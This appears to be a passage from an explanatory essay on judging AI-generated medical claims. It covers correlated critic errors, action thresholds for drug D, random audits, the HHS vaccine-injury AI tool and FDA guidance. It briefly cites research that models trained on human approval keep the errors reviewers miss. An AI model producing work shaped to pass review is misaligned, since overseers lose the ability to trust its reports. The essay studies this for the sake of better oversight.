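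*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI-written research may be closer to the second case. The paper is about AI safety research, but most of its reasons also apply to medical claims. Models share training data and methods, and they may also make mistakes that no human would make and that human reviewers aren't used to looking for. Because developers train models on human approval, the errors that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors, but for a claim like the one about drug D, that may take decades or never happen.

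They also argue that debate offers no good way to combine evidence that shares the same errors. A debate follows one line of argument at a time, so each of the 27 studies that linked paracetamol to developmental disorders might survive its own debate even if most of them share the same confounding. The reviewer has to make the debate about whether all the studies could be wrong for the same reason.

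Letting AI judges confer may not help. Carro and colleagues found that when panels of similar judges deliberated, a correct minority switched to a wrong answer more often than an incorrect minority switched to the right one. The pattern reversed in more varied panels. It is safer to collect each critic's objections before any critic sees the others'.

The planted-error test can also show whether a second critic is worth having. Suppose two critics each miss 20 of 50 errors. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about eight of the same errors. If they both miss the same 18, the second critic finds only two errors that the first missed, and the reviewer should replace it with something that works differently, such as a rule-based program that checks dates and doses, a critic that sees the data but not the report, or a doctor who prescribes blood pressure drugs and can say which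 patients don't get drug D.

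## Deciding what to do while the truth is unknown

After all these checks, the reviewer still has only a probability that the claim is true. If a genetic study supported the claim about drug D, that probability would be about 8%. That is too low to believe the claim, but it may be high enough to justify some action.

### The possible decisions

A reviewer can choose more than one of these.

| Decision | What it involves | When it makes sense |
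|---|---|---|
| Discard | Stop work on the claim | Even a cheap test would cost more than it could gain |
| Register | File the claim with a probability and a review date | Always, even for discarded claims |
| Test further | Pay for negative controls, a genetic study or a trial | Some possible result would change a later decision |
| Publish with limits | Report the finding and what it doesn't support | Other researchers could use or test it |
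| Warn | Tell doctors and patients about a possible harm | The harm is serious and people can avoid it cheaply |
| Change care | Start, stop or switch a treatment | The probability is above the action threshold |

Publishing with limits is hard because readers and later papers tend to drop the limits. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, calls this "claim drift" and recommends that every report state both the strongest claim its evidence supports and the stronger claim it doesn't support. For drug D, the first statement could be "In one set of health records, the calibrated hazard ratio for dementia was 0.90, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.14." The second could be "This analysis does not show that taking drug D lowers the risk of dementia."

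### The threshold for changing care

Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being true. Acting on it brings a benefit *B* if it is true and does harm *H* if it is false, both compared with not acting. The expected gain is

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H*,

which is positive when

*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Suppose 100 people switch to drug D to prevent dementia. If the claim is true, together they gain 3 years of healthy life. If it is false, together they lose 1 year to side effects and poorer control of blood pressure. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. If the claim has an 8% chance of being true, switching would lose an average of 0.68 years per 100 people (0.08 × 3 − 0.92 × 1), so doctors should not prescribe drug D to prevent dementia. They can go on prescribing it for blood pressure.

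The threshold is only as accurate as the estimates of benefit and harm used to calculate it. If the drug's true hazard ratio were 0.90 instead of 0.80, the benefit would be about half as large and the threshold would rise to 40%. If the harm from switching were only 0.2 years, the threshold would fall to about 6%, and the 8% claim would pass. The reviewer should report the assumed benefit and harm with the threshold, so that a doctor or patient who weighs them differently can recalculate it.

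### Whether a trial is worth its cost

A trial can be worth running long before the treatment is worth prescribing, because doctors would change their prescriptions only if the trial succeeded. The trial for drug D would need about 14,000 people for five years. Suppose the trial costs $70 million, a million people could switch to the drug afterwards, and the health system is willing to pay $50,000 for a year of healthy life.

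The trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 2.5% chance of showing a false one. (The usual 5% threshold also allows for results in the harmful direction.) At 8%, the expected gain per 100 people is

0.08 × 0.80 × 3 − 0.92 × 0.025 × 1 = 0.169 years.

For a million people that comes to 1,690 years, worth about $85 million, so the trial is just worth its cost. Without the genetic result, the claim has only a 2% chance of being true, and the trial would be worth about $12 million. With these numbers, the trial is worth running if the claim has at least about a 7% chance of being true, compared with 25% for prescribing the drug.

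The genetic study should therefore come first. It has about a 13% chance of a positive result, and a positive result would make the trial worth roughly $15 million more than it costs. The study is thus worth nearly $2 million, far more than an analysis of published genetic data should cost. But the trial's margin is small, and discounting benefits that arrive years later could erase it. A public funder would also have to provide the money.

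### When the claim is about a harm

Now suppose the agent had claimed that drug D causes liver failure, again with an 8% chance of being true. Other blood pressure drugs work about as well, so switching 100 users to one of them loses only 1 year of healthy life per year of use if the claim is false. If the claim is true, switching saves 19 years. The threshold for acting is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%, so an 8% chance is enough to justify switching.

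Each year of delay here also loses an average of 0.6 years of healthy life per 100 users (0.08 × 19 − 0.92 × 1), or 6,000 years among a million users. People who wait on the liver claim keep taking a drug that may be injuring them, whereas those who wait on the dementia claim miss a benefit that probably doesn't exist.

But a low threshold can produce so many false warnings that doctors learn to ignore them. If every warning rested on an 8% chance of being true, about 11 of every 12 would be false. The harm from a false warning should include this loss of trust and any health benefits people give up by following the warning. If stopping a vaccine would mean losing 9 years of healthy life when the suspicion is false and gaining 3 when it is true, the threshold for stopping it is 75%.

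The first licensed rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, shows how a temporary measure can help. In July 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a report on 15 infants who developed a bowel obstruction after receiving it. The CDC said that the evidence suggested a causal link but did not establish one, according to *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, a CIDRAP opinion piece by the doctor Jake Scott. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.) The CDC recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. Studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants then showed that the risk was real, and the vaccine left the market. Postponing doses needs much less certainty than withdrawing a vaccine, because health officials can reverse a postponement within months.

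### Learning how often the system is wrong

All of these decisions depend on the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the claim is true, so the reviewer needs to check whether such estimates are reliable. One way is to keep a register. Each entry records the exact claim, the version of the AI system, the number of tests the system ran, the reviewer's probability, the decision and the date of the next review. It also specifies in advance which result would confirm the claim, so that the system's developer can't later describe a weak result as a success.

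Once answers arrive, the reviewer can score the forecasts. A common method is to count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, and average the results, with lower scores being better. An 8% forecast scores 0.006 if the claim is false and 0.85 if true. When few claims are true, a low average is easy to get. If 7% are true, somebody who answers "7%" every time scores 0.065, so the reviewer's forecasts need to score lower than that.

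The choice of claims to test matters even more than the scoring. Funders pay for trials of the most promising claims, which makes the system look better than it is. Suppose the register holds 1,000 claims. Reviewers rated 100 of them promising, and 30 of those are true. Of the other 900, 40 are true. Overall, 7% of the claims are true, but someone who tests only the promising ones will find that 30% are, and will never learn that the reviewers rejected more true claims than they accepted.

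The remedy is to choose claims for testing at random, with known probabilities. The probabilities don't have to be equal, but none can be zero. If the reviewer tests half of the promising claims and a tenth of the rest, the expected result is:

| Group | Claims | Tested | Found true | Estimated true in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 100 | 50 | 15 | 15 ÷ 0.5 = 30 |
| Others | 900 | 90 | 4 | 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 |

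The raw success rate is 19 out of 140, or 14%, twice the true rate. Dividing each group's count of true claims by that group's sampling probability gives the correct total, 70 out of 1,000. The estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 11%, because each true claim found in the second group counts as ten.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) uses a refined version of this method to measure how often AI agents complete tasks. The refined method starts with a predicted result for every task. For each task that a person has audited, it adds the prediction's error divided by the probability of that audit. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are bad, though good predictions make it more precise.

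They compared this with measuring an AI judge's error rates once and using them to correct every agent's score, which takes less work. In a partly simulated test with four agents, the one-time correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and ranked the agents incorrectly in all 250 attempts. With random audits, the average error stayed below 0.3 points. The one-time correction fails because a judge's error rate depends on what it is judging, and different agents produce different kinds of work. A critic tested on short reports could likewise do much worse on long ones.

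People also tend to check results repeatedly and stop when they like what they see. Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every task in 200 simulated runs of up to 3,000 tasks. Only 53.5% of the runs had intervals that all included the true success rate, compared with 99.5% for wider intervals based on the same betting idea as POPPER's e-values.

The guarantee from Ameur and colleagues applies to one unchanging agent, but by the time a dementia trial ends, the developer will have replaced the system several times. Definitive tests are also too expensive to run by the hundred, since 140 trials at $70 million each would cost almost $10 billion. A realistic audit would sample claims with faster outcomes, such as infections or blood pressure, though the error rate might be different for dementia. Ameur and colleagues tested their method on AI agents' tasks, so using it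 for medical claims is an extrapolation, although the arithmetic is the same.

### The vaccine-injury tool

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is developing a generative AI tool that would produce many claims about vaccine harm. The department's 2025 inventory of AI uses describes a tool that finds patterns in reports of vaccine injuries and generates hypotheses about vaccines' negative effects, according to Mother Jones' *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool* (first published by Wired).

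The project began in December 2023, before Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary. The previous year's entry, HHS's *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, describes a more modest plan, in which a language model would help reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) search the reports. It classifies the project as affecting neither rights nor safety. That classification is reasonable for a search tool but less so for a tool that proposes new vaccine harms.

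The reports come from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and the FDA set up in 1990. Anyone can submit a report, and nobody has to verify it first. The reports have no control group, and the system doesn't record how many people received each vaccine. Suppose a million people get a vaccine, and one person in 10,000 develops some disease each year whether vaccinated or not. About 12 of the million will develop it within six weeks of the injection by coincidence. Twelve reports could therefore all be coincidental, and a language model can't determine from the reports alone whether the vaccine caused any of the cases.

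Even so, VAERS has found real dangers. It flagged a rare clotting disorder after the Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine, and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after the mRNA vaccines. Researchers then checked the myocarditis signal in data that had a comparison group. CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, another opinion piece, cites national records on 5.1 million children in England, which showed slightly more myocarditis cases than expected among adolescents after their second dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, but no increase among children aged 5 to 11. A tool that found such a signal a few weeks earlier could prevent serious injuries. The existing system may also miss signals, a concern Block raised in a 2023 BMJ investigation, *Is the US's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System broken?*

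Critics mostly object to what might happen after the tool produces a hypothesis. Experts told Wired that Kennedy could use its output to further an anti-vaccine agenda. Jesse Goodman of Georgetown University thinks language models might detect unknown safety problems. But he expects many false alerts that skilled people would have to investigate, and the CDC has lost many staff. Leslie Lenert of Rutgers University, who once ran the CDC's informatics centre, said that some people at the FDA already treat VAERS as more than exploratory.

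A dispute over children's deaths supports Lenert's concern. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine centre, told staff in a memo that Covid-19 vaccines had caused at least 10 of 96 child deaths reported to VAERS. The centre's own scientists reviewed all 96, using medical records and autopsies where they had them. CIDRAP gives their classification:

| How likely the vaccine was the cause | Deaths |
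|---|---|
| Certain | 0 |
| Probable | 2 |
| Possible | 5 |
| Unlikely | 62 |
| Impossible to assess | 27 |

Even if the vaccine caused every death classed as probable or possible, the total would be seven. "Possible" means only that the timing fits and that another disease or drug could also explain the death. The scientists decided separately whether to warn people and whether to change care, and they recommended a stronger warning on the label but no change in who should get the vaccine. The memo described uncertain cases as proven deaths. A tool that writes a fluent explanation for every cluster of reports would make that mistake easier.

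HHS had not deployed the tool when it published the 2025 inventory in January 2026, and no launch was publicly known by early December. The reporting system is also changing. In March the FDA launched an AI-powered platform that publishes reports on vaccines, drugs and other products in real time. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* says it is unclear how anyone will verify those reports. The new platform was supposed to replace VAERS, but in October HHS was still talking about modernizing VAERS.

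*HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes the October plan, which includes both a clinic for people who report vaccine injuries and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. Easier reporting could help find rare harms that doctors now have no time to write up. But the payments will probably increase reports even if injuries don't increase, and a tool that looks for increases could wrongly flag the rise as a new danger. The tool's hypotheses should be registered and then tested in records that include vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Until then, the reports alone don't justify telling anyone to refuse a vaccine.

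### What regulators ask for

The FDA's main document on AI evidence about drugs is FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft from January 2025. It proposes seven steps for a company that wants to rely on an AI model's output:

1. Define the question.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role in answering it.
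3. Assess the model's risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

Step 3 assesses risk by combining how much the decision depends on the model with how bad a wrong decision would be. If a company used only the agent's analysis to seek approval for drug D as a dementia treatment, the risk would be high on both counts. The risk would be low if a laboratory used the same analysis to choose which of 65 drugs to test in cells. Step 3 follows the same reasoning as the action threshold, but without a number.

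The FDA's website still labelled the document a draft, "not for implementation", in June 2026, and no final version had appeared by December. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. Updates may also appear under "Super Intelligence", the term the agency now uses for AI under an executive order (FDA, 2026).

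The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also published ten joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. These are broader than the draft and ask developers, for example, to define the context of use and match their checks to the risk. Officials from both agencies said in June that international cooperation was influencing their AI policies, according to RAPS's *DIA*.

Neither document helps much with a claim like the one about drug D. Big Molecule Watch's *FDA publishes its first draft guidance on use of artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that the FDA's draft explicitly excludes drug discovery. The joint principles don't say how probable a claim should be before someone funds a trial. That gap is sensible for a regulator, because a bad hypothesis harms no patients if nobody acts on it. But an AI-generated claim can influence doctors and patients through a paper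 or a news story without any company submitting it to a regulator. The funder, journal or hospital has to set its own standard for such claims.

### Reviewers' time and responsibility

An autonomous research system called FARS began running on 12 February 2026 and wrote more than 166 papers in 417 hours. If a careful review takes a working day, one person would need 33 weeks to review them all. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a tool built to help people decide which of these papers to read. Automated review scores were little help, because about three-quarters of the first 103 papers scored between 5 and 6. The tool therefore also shows how unusual each paper is and which weaknesses keep recurring. Pal and Mueller say that it doesn't check whether any claim is true.

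Reviewers' time is best spent on medical claims where more review could change a high-stakes decision. If the threshold for changing care is a 25% chance that the claim is true, another day on a claim that is 1% likely to be true will rarely matter, while a day on one at 20% could. Reviewers can also make the submitter do the routine work first, much as some journals now require extra evidence with NHANES papers. The submitter would supply the full log, a plan filed in advance and the results of the negative controls before anyone reads the claim. Reviewers should also reserve some hours each week for random audits, because urgent claims will otherwise take all their time.

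Reviewers are still needed when AI use grows. HHS expanded its use of AI while cutting its workforce, and some of its new pilots are meant to relieve staff shortages, according to FedScoop. If the department uses AI to generate more hypotheses while employing fewer people who can investigate them, unchecked claims will accumulate.

Reviewers also have lopsided incentives. If a reviewer approves a useless drug that injures people, those patients can be identified and can sue, but if the reviewer rejects a drug that would have prevented dementia, nobody can identify the people it would have spared. A reviewer who is blamed only for visible mistakes will reject too many treatments. For suspected harms, the same pressure can produce too many warnings, because a missed danger makes the news while a false alarm does a little harm to each of many patients. Random audits of rejected claims help by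 estimating how many were wrongly rejected.

An AI system can't lose a job or a medical licence, so people have to answer for each part of the decision, and the register should name them. The developer is responsible for the log, including any omissions, and the reviewer for the probability. The official or doctor who acts on that probability is responsible for the judgment about benefits and harms, and for any overstatement of the evidence, like the one in the memo on children's deaths.

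Nobody deserves blame just because a claim they judged unlikely turned out to be true. If a reviewer gives each of 40 claims an 8% chance of being true, about three should be true. If ten are, the reviewer has been too sceptical and needs to raise their next forecasts.
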